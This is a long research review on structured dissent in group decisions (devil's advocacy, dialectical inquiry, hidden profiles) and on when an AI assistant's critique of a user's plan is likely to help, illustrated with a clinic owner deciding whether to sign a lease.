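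The evidence on this point is less favourable to devil's advocacy. Members accepted decisions less in the 1986 and 1989 studies and were less willing to work together in the 1993 study. Only the small 1991 experiment provides contrary evidence, and Priem and colleagues did not test devil's advocacy. A critic who finds faults without helping to build a replacement may leave people without a plan of their own to accept. On the present evidence, a designer who chooses devil's advocacy should expect some loss of acceptance, while dialectical inquiry could raise or lower it.

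### How practice changed people's reactions

As the managers in the 1989 experiment gained experience, they made faster and better decisions, re-evaluated their assumptions more and reacted more favourably. People evidently dislike a new procedure partly because it is unfamiliar. The first time four partners split into planners and critics, they have to work out what the critics may say, how long to argue and whether anyone will hold it against them afterwards, but by the third time they already know.

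Re-evaluation and favourable reactions increased together. If people disliked structured dissent simply because it made them question their own ideas, we would expect them to like it less as they questioned those ideas more. The managers' experience suggests that people can learn to examine a plan harder and mind doing so less.

The practice effect is limited evidence for structured dissent because it also appeared in the consensus groups. The managers may have become more comfortable with one another, or with the kind of problem they were solving, whatever procedure they used. Schweiger and colleagues do not report that the difference in acceptance between the procedures disappeared.

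Still, a single rating after the first session is a poor basis for rejecting a critic. A fairer comparison would have one group use the critic several times and another use plain help just as often, then ask both for ratings at the end. Managers in a study generally come back when the researchers ask them to, but outside a study, someone who finds the critic annoying on the first day can stop using it and may never reach the later sessions. First impressions are therefore a reasonable guide to whether people will give a critic another chance.

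### When disagreement about a plan becomes personal

The management scholar Allen Amason proposed an explanation for why conflict might help a decision but hurt the people making it. *Distinguishing the Effects of Functional and Dysfunctional Conflict on Strategic Decision Making* (Amason, 1996) reported that, in two samples of top management teams, conflict had consistent but contradictory effects on decision quality, consensus and members' feelings about one another. Researchers now usually separate task conflict, which is disagreement about the content of the work, from relationship conflict, which is friction between people. Task conflict can expose errors, but it causes problems when it turns into relationship conflict.

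A disagreement about a task can quickly become personal. One partner says the forecast of new patients is too high, and the partner who wrote it takes this to mean she is bad at forecasting. She defends the number more firmly than she believes in it, and the others start discussing her tone. Guenter, van Emmerik and colleagues (2016), in *When Task Conflict Becomes Personal*, describe task conflict as often leading to relationship conflict.

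If Amason is right, task conflict should be most harmful when relationship conflict accompanies it. Large reviews of real and experimental teams allow a partial test. They report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that more conflict goes with less of the outcome. The first such review, De Dreu and Weingart's (2003) *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction*, found that both kinds of conflict went with poorer performance and lower satisfaction, although textbooks had described task conflict as good for performance.

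De Wit (2013), in *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict*, reported a much larger analysis of 116 studies and 8,880 groups, which he had published with Greer and Jehn the year before. Task conflict had average correlations of −.24 with members' satisfaction, −.45 with trust and −.31 with commitment. Relationship conflict had stronger negative correlations with all three (−.54, −.53 and −.47, respectively). Commitment here mostly means attachment to the group, not willingness to carry out a particular decision.

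Task conflict, however, was almost unrelated to performance, with an average correlation of −.01, compared with −.23 in De Dreu and Weingart's review. The correlation was more positive in studies that measured decision quality or financial results than in those that used general ratings of performance. So teams that disagreed more about their work performed about as well on average, but their members were less satisfied. In the 1986 experiment, members of the conflict groups were also less satisfied, but those groups performed better than the others.

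De Wit then tested the link between the two kinds of conflict. In some studies, the teams with more task conflict also had much more relationship conflict, while in others the two were only loosely related. Across 21 studies, he estimated how the connection between task conflict and satisfaction changed with the strength of that link:

correlation of task conflict with satisfaction = 0.16 − 0.84 × correlation of task conflict with relationship conflict

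When the two kinds of conflict are unrelated, the formula gives 0.16, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. It gives −0.26 when they correlate at 0.5 and −0.51 when they correlate at 0.8. Amason's explanation predicts this pattern. Disagreement about the work seems to reduce satisfaction only a little unless it is accompanied by personal friction, when the reduction is much larger.

More recent evidence is less favourable to task conflict. Yuan, Yin and Sun, in *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, analysed 268 samples and found an average correlation with performance of −.09 for task conflict and −.28 for relationship conflict. The effect of task conflict varied widely around that small average, with an estimated true correlation between −.48 and .30 in 80% of settings. They too found that task conflict was associated with poorer performance where it was more closely linked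 to relationship conflict.

Yuan and colleagues also found reasons to be careful with all these numbers. The correlation between task conflict and performance was more negative when team members rated their own performance, and when researchers measured conflict and performance at the same time. Teams may argue because they are already failing, and unhappy members may remember more conflict than there was. Studies that used one newer questionnaire also reported a much weaker link between task and relationship conflict than studies that used the standard one, so some of what the standard questions measure as task conflict may be personal friction.

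These reviews are also hard to apply to structured dissent because they relate outcomes to the amount of conflict that members reported, whatever its cause. People know that an official critic has a duty to object, so the plan's author has less reason to take the objection as an insult. On the other hand, a procedure can force people to attack work they would otherwise have left alone. The reviews support Amason's account of how disagreement does harm, but they do not show how often devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry triggers that process.

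Simko's dialectical exchange lowered perceived conflict while keeping the debate. Managers were significantly more satisfied with it than with ordinary dialectical inquiry, but MBA students and undergraduates were not. The managers' exchange teams also led the game, which may explain their greater satisfaction.

### Whether lower acceptance is a harm

A fall in acceptance is a loss only if people had good reason to accept the decision as fully as they did. Suppose the partners are 90% sure that the second clinic will survive for two years, when its real chance is 60%. After a critique, they negotiate a better lease, which raises the chance to 75%, and their confidence falls to 75%. This would probably appear as lower acceptance on a questionnaire, even though the partners now have a better plan and judge its chances correctly. If their confidence fell to 50% instead, they would be too pessimistic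 about the improved plan.

The 1986 and 1989 experiments give some support to the first interpretation. Judges rated the consensus groups' decisions lower, yet their members accepted them more. Some of that extra acceptance must have come from something other than the quality of the decision, such as a pleasant discussion or the knowledge that everyone had agreed. Losing that kind of acceptance does little harm. However, an average for each procedure cannot show whether members of the conflict groups doubted weak decisions more than strong ones, so we can't conclude that they had reached the right level of confidence. A critique that lowered acceptance of every plan by the same amount would only discourage people, without helping them tell weak plans from strong ones.

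Teams that debate a plan and agree on it can also become overconfident. In Simko's study, the two teams of MBA students that used dialectical inquiry finished first and last in the game. The average and spread he reports imply that all eighteen of their answers about acceptance were "agree" or "strongly agree", so even the members of the last-placed team were content with the assumptions they had relied on.

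People can also doubt a plan and still work hard for it. A partner who gives the clinic a 75% chance of success may think it well worth a year's effort, while another who is certain of success may see no need to hurry. Questionnaires that combine acceptance and commitment cannot distinguish a partner with realistic doubts from one who has given up. A designer who wants to restore commitment after a critique therefore needs to know whether acceptance or commitment has changed, because reassurance could bring back the false confidence the critique removed.

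Lingering doubt also does more harm when a plan depends on people's sustained effort after the decision. Signing the lease takes an afternoon, and a partner's reservations don't affect it. But finding a physiotherapist willing to work at a half-empty site and visiting local doctors for referrals through the first winter take months, and a partner who never accepted the decision can do both badly without anyone noticing.

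## What carries over from human groups to one person and an AI assistant

An assistant that criticises the clinic owner's plan differs from a critical colleague in ways that could change the effect of the criticism. It may object only because someone told it to. It has never seen her booking system or her town, so it may have few facts that she lacks. She is also alone with it and can end the conversation at any time. Researchers have studied each of these differences, mostly in people and for other reasons.

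### Objections from people who are playing a role

Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. Contrived dissent, such as devil's advocacy, is disagreement that a role or an instruction calls for. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had doubted for years that role-played objections would affect people's thinking the way real ones do. She and her colleagues published two experiments on the question in 2001, both of which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

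In one experiment, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight bands that ran from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000". Every participant initially favoured less than $150,000, as Nemeth expected from earlier trials. The experimenters had written all the messages that seemed to come from the other three members. Two of the three always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. The dissenter made the same arguments whether participants believed they were hearing a personal opinion or knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

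Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent listed the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held. If the clinic owner reacted the same way, she would finish reading a critique with more reasons to sign the lease than she had before.

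*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) found that people suggested more and better solutions to a management problem after authentic dissent than after any version of devil's advocacy. An accomplice of the experimenters typed the same scripted objections in every condition. Of the participants who faced a devil's advocate, some did not know the advocate's own position, some knew that the advocate privately disagreed with the script, and some knew that the advocate believed it. These differences had no effect, so even a sincere objection was less useful when the experimenter had asked for it.

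Nemeth thinks people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they cannot persuade that person to change position. In an interview with Schlitz (*Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*), she gave an example of what she considers the nearest substitute for a real dissenter. After choosing a stock to buy, staff at the investment firm Finchwood Capital spend several days writing out why the choice is wrong, then answer questions about their argument. This dissent is also assigned, so Nemeth evidently believes enough effort can make up for some of the missing conviction.

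The injury-case experiment resembles a conversation with an assistant more than most group research does, because each participant was really one person reading prepared text on a screen. But the participants thought they were dealing with other people, and in the management experiment only the dissenter followed a script. The experiments also measured thoughts and proposed solutions, while Schwenk's meta-analyses, which favoured devil's advocacy over expert advice, measured performance on decision tasks. The two sets of results are compatible if role-played criticism is better than none and real disagreement is better still. The extra thoughts in defence of the first view are harder to reconcile with that, and are a good reason not to assume that every objection will make a user more open-minded.

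Experienced decision makers also seem to respond more to real disagreement than to devil's advocacy. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or were split two to one, and had some groups of each kind use devil's advocacy. Real differences in preference did more than devil's advocacy to prevent groups from seeking mostly information that favoured the option they already preferred.

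Confidence was also an important part of the explanation in the 2002 experiment. People who are sure of their choice have little reason to look for evidence against it, and a colleague who actually prefers something else makes them less sure. The lower acceptance that Schweiger and colleagues found after structured dissent may therefore partly be a sign that the criticism was working. If an objection leaves the clinic owner as confident as before, she probably won't check her patients' addresses.

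Assigned criticism may still be useful when some real doubt already exists. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation of commitment, the tendency to continue with a losing course of action or put even more into it. Groups of three divided money between two alternatives over several decisions. Escalation fell in groups with both mixed preferences and an assigned devil's advocate, possibly because the role allowed members to express doubts they would otherwise have dropped. A lone user can have mixed preferences too. If the second clinic lost money for a year and its owner privately wondered whether to close it, a critique might help her take that doubt seriously, though the experiment did not test people working alone.

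### What an objection adds when the facts are scattered

Groups also make poor decisions when each member holds facts that the others need. Researchers study this with a hidden profile, a task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the first such experiment in 1985. The best option was chosen by 83% of the groups when every member had all the information, but by only 18% when it was divided among them.

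In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked groups of three to choose a pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates had ten attributes, such as an ability to concentrate for long periods or a reputation as a know-it-all. The table shows how the candidates looked to one member and to a group that had pooled all its information.

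| Candidate | Advantages one member knows | Disadvantages one member knows | Advantages after pooling | Disadvantages after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B or D (each) | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

All three members know the same four advantages of Candidate A, but each knows a different two of A's six disadvantages. All three also know Candidate C's three disadvantages and one of C's seven advantages, and each knows a different two of the other six advantages. Before the discussion, each member has good reason to prefer A, B or D, although C is clearly the best candidate once they pool what they know.

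The students studied their information for 25 minutes, said whom they preferred and then handed the information back. The experimenters then put them into groups according to those preferences. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member knew some things the others did not. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision. The results for the 135 groups were:

| Preferences before discussion | Groups choosing Candidate C |
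|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

So disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed brought up 71% of the available information, compared with 54% in groups that agreed, and talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15. Members of one group that agreed from the start compared preferences, found that they matched and made their choice without mentioning any facts about the candidates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues attribute the benefit mainly to more intensive discussion, and partly to members focusing less on facts that everyone knew or that supported their own preference.

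A critic may therefore help without knowing the answer, because the objection makes other people search what they know. The clinic owner most needs to know how many of her patients live near the new site. The assistant cannot know this unless she tells it, but she has their addresses. If the assistant objects that the second clinic could take patients from the first, she has a reason to check the addresses, even if the assistant's guess about the number is badly wrong.

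This reasoning goes a little beyond what the experiment tested. The mistaken dissenters had no better information than their colleagues, but each held some facts that the others lacked, so arguing with them could bring out something new. An assistant that knows only what the owner has typed has less to add, although its general knowledge of leases or small businesses may fill some gaps. The owner can also simply ignore the assistant, whereas group members could not do this to a dissenter because every group had to reach unanimity.

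The benefit of mistaken dissent is also uncertain. It rests on 14 successful groups and only just reached statistical significance. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit in 1985, when 12% of their divided groups and 24% of their agreeing groups chose correctly. The improvement was much larger when one member favoured the right candidate. Some of that could be due to the members themselves, since the experimenters could not choose who would prefer Candidate C, and those who did may have been better judges. Still, an assistant will probably help far more if its objections are usually right than if it merely disagrees.

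Contrived dissent can also help groups when information is scattered among their members. Roberto (2012) describes an experiment in which groups tried to solve a murder mystery designed by Stasser. In some groups, the experimenters asked one member to question assumptions, probe the others' reasoning and encourage them to think differently. *Uncovering Hidden Profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) reports that these groups made better decisions but had more personal friction than groups that discussed the case freely.

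This result seems to conflict with Nemeth's, but the tasks were different. Each member of the murder mystery groups held a clue, and someone asking awkward questions could get them to share it. Nemeth's participants had to think of something new by themselves. Role-played objections may get people to report what they know without making them doubt their beliefs. If so, an assistant's critique should be most useful when the owner has relevant facts she has not thought to mention.

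### One reader instead of a group

These procedures may not work at all without a group, a question Valacich and Schwenk addressed in a 1994 paper on individuals and groups. Part of the benefit in groups depends on having several members. Schweiger and Sandberg found that structured dissent helped groups produce better work than their average member had produced alone, but the clinic owner has no group whose abilities she can use.

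Other benefits do not depend on a group. In Cosier's 1978 retail game, students working alone earned more when a critique came with the expert's plan. Mitroff's objection that such experiments left out the debate matters less here, because a manager who reads advice and a written critique alone is doing much what Cosier's students did.

Fjermestad separated active from passive participation, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly caution that reading a different opinion on paper may not have the same effect as discussing it in a group. A conversation with an assistant falls somewhere between the two. If the owner replies that most of her patients come from the other side of town, the assistant can take that into account, which a printed critique could not do. But she can also skip the objection and ask for the letter to the bank. Being able to converse with an assistant therefore does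 not guarantee active participation, and a user who only skims the critique is in much the same position as Cosier's students.

Communicating in writing does not seem to be a serious obstacle. In a 1995 experiment by Valacich and Schwenk, groups working through computers considered more alternative solutions than groups meeting face to face and were more satisfied with the process. They needed more rounds of voting to agree, but this drawback does not apply to a person deciding alone.

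Psychologists have also tested a method that requires no group or dissenter. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that people often misjudge evidence because they never consider that the opposite of what they believe might be true. Their two experiments, with 150 participants, examined how people interpret new evidence on social issues and test their impressions of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others material that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

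This result is encouraging for AI assistants because it didn't depend on anyone believing that a dissenter was sincere. The participants did the thinking themselves, as the staff at Finchwood do when they write their memos. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) found that the same strategy, considering the opposite, counteracts anchoring, the tendency of a number people have already seen to pull their later estimates towards it. Once the clinic owner has written in her budget that new patients will fill two thirds of the appointments, even her pessimistic estimates may stay close to that figure. Thinking of reasons why it could be far too high should help her more than a reminder to be realistic.

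These experiments tested judgements about evidence, people and numbers, not whole plans. A person can also think of a few weak objections and feel reassured by how easily she answers them. An assistant could suggest a serious objection she had missed, but she may discount it if she thinks the assistant is objecting for the sake of it.

### When the objector is a language model

An assistant that objects because a developer or user told it to find fault with every plan is producing contrived dissent, since it would have objected whatever the plan's owner had written. An assistant that reports its own assessment comes closer to authentic dissent, because it criticises only some plans and can change its assessment when the owner gives a good answer. "Its own assessment" can simply mean the conclusion it reaches when nothing in its instructions or the conversation pushes it towards agreeing or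 disagreeing, so the model does not need to have convictions as a person does.

Nemeth's second experiment suggests that this difference may not be enough. The sincere devil's advocate also believed the objections, but participants still responded less well because the experimenter had requested them. A user who presses a "challenge my plan" button has also requested the objection, so she may treat it as part of an exercise, even if the assistant would have given the same assessment without the button.

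*Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research showing that people asked to argue for something they do not believe can struggle, and produce superficial or unpersuasive arguments. Language models may avoid this weakness of human devil's advocates, because they can write a detailed case for almost any position. But Nemeth used exactly the same words for the authentic dissenter and the devil's advocate, so weak arguments cannot explain her results. Better writing may make contrived dissent more informative without making people take it more seriously.

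Some recent experiments bear on whether users treat a model's own assessment as authentic dissent. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied 96 people in 24 online groups. They steered three "seniors" in each group towards a cautious option and one "junior" towards a bolder one. The junior believed that the seniors would decide on a bonus. Each group held one discussion without AI and another with it. In half of the groups, an agent built on GPT-4o posted counterarguments every eight turns, usually as gentle questions. In the other half, the junior could also send the agent private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

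The juniors liked the AI's counterarguments. Their satisfaction with the decision rose by about 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, and they felt less marginalised. About 80% of the final decisions matched the seniors' preference, with or without the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Some seniors also noticed that the AI changed its position depending on what the group favoured, which made it seem contrarian and less credible. The seniors' reaction matters more for an assistant because, like the seniors, a user with a plan has a preferred option and the power to decide.

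The reworded messages carried the junior's real objections, but the seniors saw them under the AI's label and could dismiss them like the AI's other messages. Juniors who used this channel reported less psychological safety, or ability to disagree openly, averaging 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for juniors in the discussions without AI. In a shorter paper on the same experiment, *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) warn that powerful members may argue against an AI's messages to strengthen their own position. That would be close to what Nemeth's participants did when they faced a devil's advocate.

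On this evidence, people give little weight to a sincere objection if it appears to come from a machine. But only twelve juniors used each version of the system. Lee and colleagues did not show the same messages under a human name, so the seniors might have ignored a human junior too. The agent's mechanical timing may also have put them off.

People alone with an AI system seem more willing to listen. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants gave their opinion, read an AI response and gave their opinion again. In 21% of cases, they switched to the AI's opposing position. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people believed. When people's belief weakened, they most often said that the AI had given them new facts or evidence and had argued clearly. Some of those who did not change their minds refused to accept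 an AI as a source, and others complained that it ignored their points or wandered off topic. The last complaint came mostly from people talking to a version not allowed to use facts.

People's accounts of why they changed their minds are not very reliable, but here they fit the hidden-profile results, in which dissent helped most when the dissenter favoured the right answer. Someone who distrusts or does not care about the critic can still check a fact. For example, if the assistant points out that eleven of the twenty addresses in the owner's notes are near the new site, the argument does not depend on whether the assistant "means" it.

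Users nevertheless push back more often when an assistant disagrees with them. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compared users' responses when an assistant challenged their position and when it endorsed it. When another language model judged the assistant to be right, users pushed back against 19.3% of challenges and 7.2% of endorsements. When that model judged the assistant to be wrong, the figures were 23.8% and 12.2%. Whether the assistant disagreed mattered more than whether it was correct. Correctness made a larger difference in a check of 150 challenges with a different judge, where users pushed back against 14% of the correct challenges and 27% of the incorrect ones. In both analyses, users did not openly resist most challenges, although those who said nothing may have ignored the point.

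Some people don't notice that an AI has disagreed with them. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* found a clear gap between the position the AI took and the position participants thought it took. In *Just the Facts*, some people whose belief had not weakened said they already agreed with the AI, although it had argued against them. Nemeth's participants, by contrast, almost certainly noticed the one member who wanted to award far more money. When an assistant's objection is lost among polite phrases and helpful suggestions, it makes no difference whether the objection is authentic.

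None of these experiments varied only the AI's reason for objecting. A direct test would repeat Nemeth's design with an assistant as the dissenter. Everyone would read the same critique, but some would learn that the assistant had been instructed to object, while others would learn that it had assessed the plan and found a problem. Designers have good reason to make an assistant's objections honest, but without such results they have little evidence that honesty alone will make the objections more persuasive.

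### Which findings carry over best

The safest finding to apply is that a person working alone can benefit from criticism of a plan as well as from advice. Cosier's experiments tested this directly by having individuals read a written critique. Research on considering the opposite also supports it, since that technique worked on individuals and did not depend on anyone's authority or sincerity. The basic situation is the same with an AI assistant, but the tasks in these studies were simpler than opening a clinic, and the size of the benefit could be quite different with real plans.

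An objection probably also helps more when it is correct and leads the user to a relevant fact. Evidence from groups whose members held different information supports this, as do people's own accounts of conversations with AI. A mistaken objection is less certain to help a lone user. In the hidden-profile experiment, mistaken dissent started a discussion among three people who each had something to contribute and had to agree before they could leave.

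The comparisons with consensus discussion transfer poorly, because a lone user has no group whose agreement could hide its members' doubts. The ranking of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry was unstable even among human groups, so it offers designers very little guidance. Findings about personal friction may not transfer either. The clinic owner might be annoyed with an assistant, but it is not a colleague who shares her office or might be after her job.

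The advantage of authentic dissent is the finding here least certain to carry over to AI assistants, although it may matter most. Nemeth found it in people in the laboratory, and it appeared again among managers in 2002. Users might give an AI's honest assessment the same weight as a sincere colleague's, or they might treat everything it writes as a performance. The seniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment mostly treated it as a performance, but they were defending a position together, while the clinic owner has nobody to agree with her that the AI can be ignored.

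## Deciding when to challenge a plan

A user has to read each objection, check it and decide what to do about it. If her plan was sound, the objection may also make her less sure of it for no good reason. An assistant should challenge a plan only when the likely benefit outweighs the added work and the risk of needless doubt.

### A rule for weighing benefit against cost

One simple rule is to challenge a plan when

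p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the chance that the plan has a serious flaw, q is the chance that the challenge gets the flaw fixed, and L is the loss the user then avoids. On the other side, c is the value of the time she spends on the challenge, and f is the loss from a false alarm, meaning a serious objection to a sound plan. She spends the time whether or not the plan is sound, but a false alarm can happen only if it is, so the formula multiplies only f by 1 − p.

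The rule is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose the plan has a 20% chance of a serious flaw, and a challenge has a 30% chance of getting it fixed. Each challenge takes $20 worth of the user's time, and a false alarm costs another $50. If the flaw would cost her $5,000, the challenge saves 0.2 × 0.3 × $5,000 = $300 on average and costs $20 + 0.8 × $50 = $60, so the assistant should raise it. If the flaw would cost only $200, the challenge saves $12 on average and still costs $60, so the assistant should help without challenging the plan. The challenge breaks even when the flaw would cost $1,000.

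The answer can change with c and f as well as with the size of the loss, but the table keeps c at $20 and f at $50.

| Situation | p | q | L | Expected saving | Expected cost | Challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease not yet signed | 0.2 | 0.3 | $5,000 | $300 | $60 | Yes |
| Small purchase | 0.2 | 0.3 | $200 | $12 | $60 | No |
| Lease already signed | 0.2 | 0.05 | $5,000 | $50 | $60 | No |
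| Lease not signed, assumptions already checked | 0.02 | 0.3 | $5,000 | $30 | $69 | No |

Once the clinic owner has signed, the flaw is just as likely and just as expensive, but she can do much less about it.

The cost of a false alarm is the easiest term to underestimate. Suppose one false alarm in fifty makes someone drop a sound plan worth $20,000. That adds $400 to the average cost of a false alarm and raises the expected cost of a challenge from $60 to $380, so even the $5,000 flaw no longer justifies a challenge. False alarms also affect later conversations, because a user who has checked three groundless objections will probably not check the fourth.

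Designers of software assistants have reasoned this way for decades. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits the computer scientist Eric Horvitz with treating a system's initiative as a decision under uncertainty, in which the designer weighs acting against the disruption of interrupting. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a longer formula that adds the benefit to the task and any long-term benefit the user endorses, then subtracts weighted penalties for interruptions, questions, mistaken actions and lost privacy. The paper treats users' trust and acceptance as evidence to interpret and warns against maximising them automatically.

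Someone or something still has to estimate p. A sycophantic model will probably underestimate it, so it could fail to raise an objection at all. One precaution is to have a model other than the one writing the reply judge whether the plan needs a challenge.

### Signs that a plan needs a challenge

An assistant has to infer these quantities from signs in the conversation. A step that is hard to undo, such as signing a lease, raises the loss if the plan is flawed. A user who has considered only one option has had less chance to notice its flaws. An untested assumption makes a serious flaw more likely, but it also gives her something specific to check, which should improve the odds of a fix. In groups, quick agreement may mean that nobody has questioned the choice. With a single user, the equivalent might be that she accepts each suggestion immediately, or that the assistant has endorsed every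 step of her plan so far.

The clinic owner's request shows at least three of these signs. She must sign by the end of next week, she has not described an alternative, and her budget depends on new patients she has not yet looked for.

An assistant that challenged the user on every consequential task would object too often. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used an automated classifier to rate 249,834 conversations with Claude by how reversible the task was, which outsiders would see the result and how much harm an error could do. Among conversations with a task to rate, 44% were consequential (they affected outsiders or were hard to undo) and another 12% were high-stakes. An assistant that objected in either group would therefore object in more than half of these conversations. The high-stakes share was about 24% in legal and financial guidance, so a designer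 might reasonably set a lower threshold for objecting there.

People already take more care in some ways when the stakes are high. Shao and colleagues found that conversations grew from an average of 6.5 turns on the most trivial tasks to 12.4 on high-stakes ones, and that users copied fewer answers unchanged. However, users substantially reworked the assistant's output in 60% of consequential conversations but only 52% of high-stakes ones, while requests for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. These users may have been checking the answers closely before relying on them, or they may have felt less able to question them, in which case a challenge from the assistant would be more useful.

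Other signs suggest that the assistant should hold back. *ProACT* (2026) describes an agent for group conversations that intervenes only when there is evidence of a breakdown and stays silent while the group is making progress or correcting itself. By the same reasoning, if the owner writes that she is mapping her patients' addresses this afternoon, the assistant has little reason to tell her that their location matters.

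### Before or after the user has stated a plan

An assistant can test a plan's assumptions only once the user has a plan, but if it waits too long, the user may have already committed to it. The best evidence on timing comes from experiments on AI help in general rather than on objections specifically.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write an essay justifying a decision about a civic problem. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot during the first third of that time, during the last third, throughout or not at all. People who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays when they had 10 minutes, but with 30 minutes, those who began on their own wrote better essays and remembered more of the documents. Participants' ratings of their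 own critical thinking hardly differed between the conditions, so users are unlikely to notice which timing suits them.

The work people do before getting help may matter more than the delay itself. In *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026), 398 people wrote an essay about the four-day working week and then, without AI help, looked for errors in AI-written passages on the same subject. One group had an ordinary chatbot while writing the essay. A second group had an assistant that would discuss the topic from the start but would write text only once the participant's draft contained a position and a supporting argument. The second group spent about five minutes longer on the essay (28.0 minutes against 23.3) and about five minutes less on the passages (17.4 against 22.2), so the two groups' total times were almost the same. The second group reported more effort but no more disruption,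 and judged the passages about as accurately as the first.

For a third group, Su and colleagues unlocked the writing feature after matching delays, regardless of what the participants had written. That group spent 20.3 minutes on the passages, significantly longer than the group that had to state a position first. Of the 60 people who received the feature, 38 had not yet written a position and a reason when it unlocked. The comparison is imperfect because the third group took part later and a software fault kept the feature from 14 of its members. It still suggests that waiting has little value unless the user thinks about the problem in the meantime.

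A reasonable policy is for the assistant to ask for the user's plan and her main reason for it, then challenge the plan before the next step she cannot undo. The clinic owner has already given both and has more than a week, so the assistant can raise the overlap in patients in its first reply, before it writes the letter. If a user has only an hour before signing, the assistant should skip any preliminary exercise and raise the most serious objection immediately.

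A drawback of this policy is that people who have stated a plan may defend it, as Nemeth's participants did when they faced a devil's advocate. If the user has not yet decided, the assistant could instead ask what would have to be true for each option to work, so that she has no position to defend.

### Letting a model choose the moment

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that decides when to object. In the experiment, 138 groups of three people discussed by text chat which of three candidates to hire as a professor. The task was a hidden profile, with the facts divided among the members. Each candidate had ten attributes, such as teaching or funding, rated average, good or exceptional. All three members saw the same four attributes, and each also saw two that the others did not. The best candidate had four exceptional ratings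 and the other two had three each, but each member's own information favoured a different candidate.

A third of the groups had no AI facilitator, a third shared one, and in the remaining third each member had a private one. The facilitator had access only to the candidate ratings that members mentioned. It could send a summary of the discussion, a nudge to someone who had said little, or a devil's advocate message arguing for a candidate other than the favourite.

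Each time someone posted a message, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5 scored all three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be at that moment. It was instructed to raise the devil's advocate score when members agreed quickly without exploring alternatives and nobody had objected, and to lower it when members already disagreed, when no one had made a concrete proposal, or when a devil's advocate message had appeared in roughly the last five messages. If the highest score exceeded 70, a second copy wrote a message of under 75 words. If anyone had posted in the meantime, the system discarded that message and scored the interventions again.

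The threshold of 70 corresponds roughly to the right-hand side of the decision rule. The scoring guide labelled 60 to 70 as moderate need and 80 to 100 as strong need, so a moderate need never triggered an interruption. Córdova and colleagues chose 70 from that guide and checked it on pilot conversations for too many or too few interruptions. They did not derive it from measured harms, and a different task might need a different number.

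Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. With a facilitator, whether private or shared, 26 of 46 did (56.5%). The odds of success were 2.69 times as high, though with so few groups the true figure could plausibly lie between 1.15 and 6.28. Groups with a shared facilitator also brought up more of the privately held facts about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 compared with 1.7 without help. Groups with private facilitators brought up 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet they chose correctly just as often as groups with a shared one, so sharing more facts cannot fully explain the improvement.

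Córdova and colleagues tested the three interventions (summaries, devil's advocate messages and nudges) only together, so their study cannot show how much of the gain came from dissent. Nearly every participant received a summary. Devil's advocate messages reached 56% of participants with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one, while nudges reached 22% and 59%, respectively. Comparing groups that received a devil's advocate message with those that did not would be misleading, because the system sent these messages to groups that had agreed quickly.

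The experiment's measure of success adds to the doubt, because a group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously for any candidate, and they sent almost 60% more messages expressing agreement. Some of the gain may have come from summaries that helped members settle on one answer, which is nearly the opposite of what a devil's advocate does. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model's objections improved the decisions, though it is good evidence that a model can time a mixture of interventions usefully.

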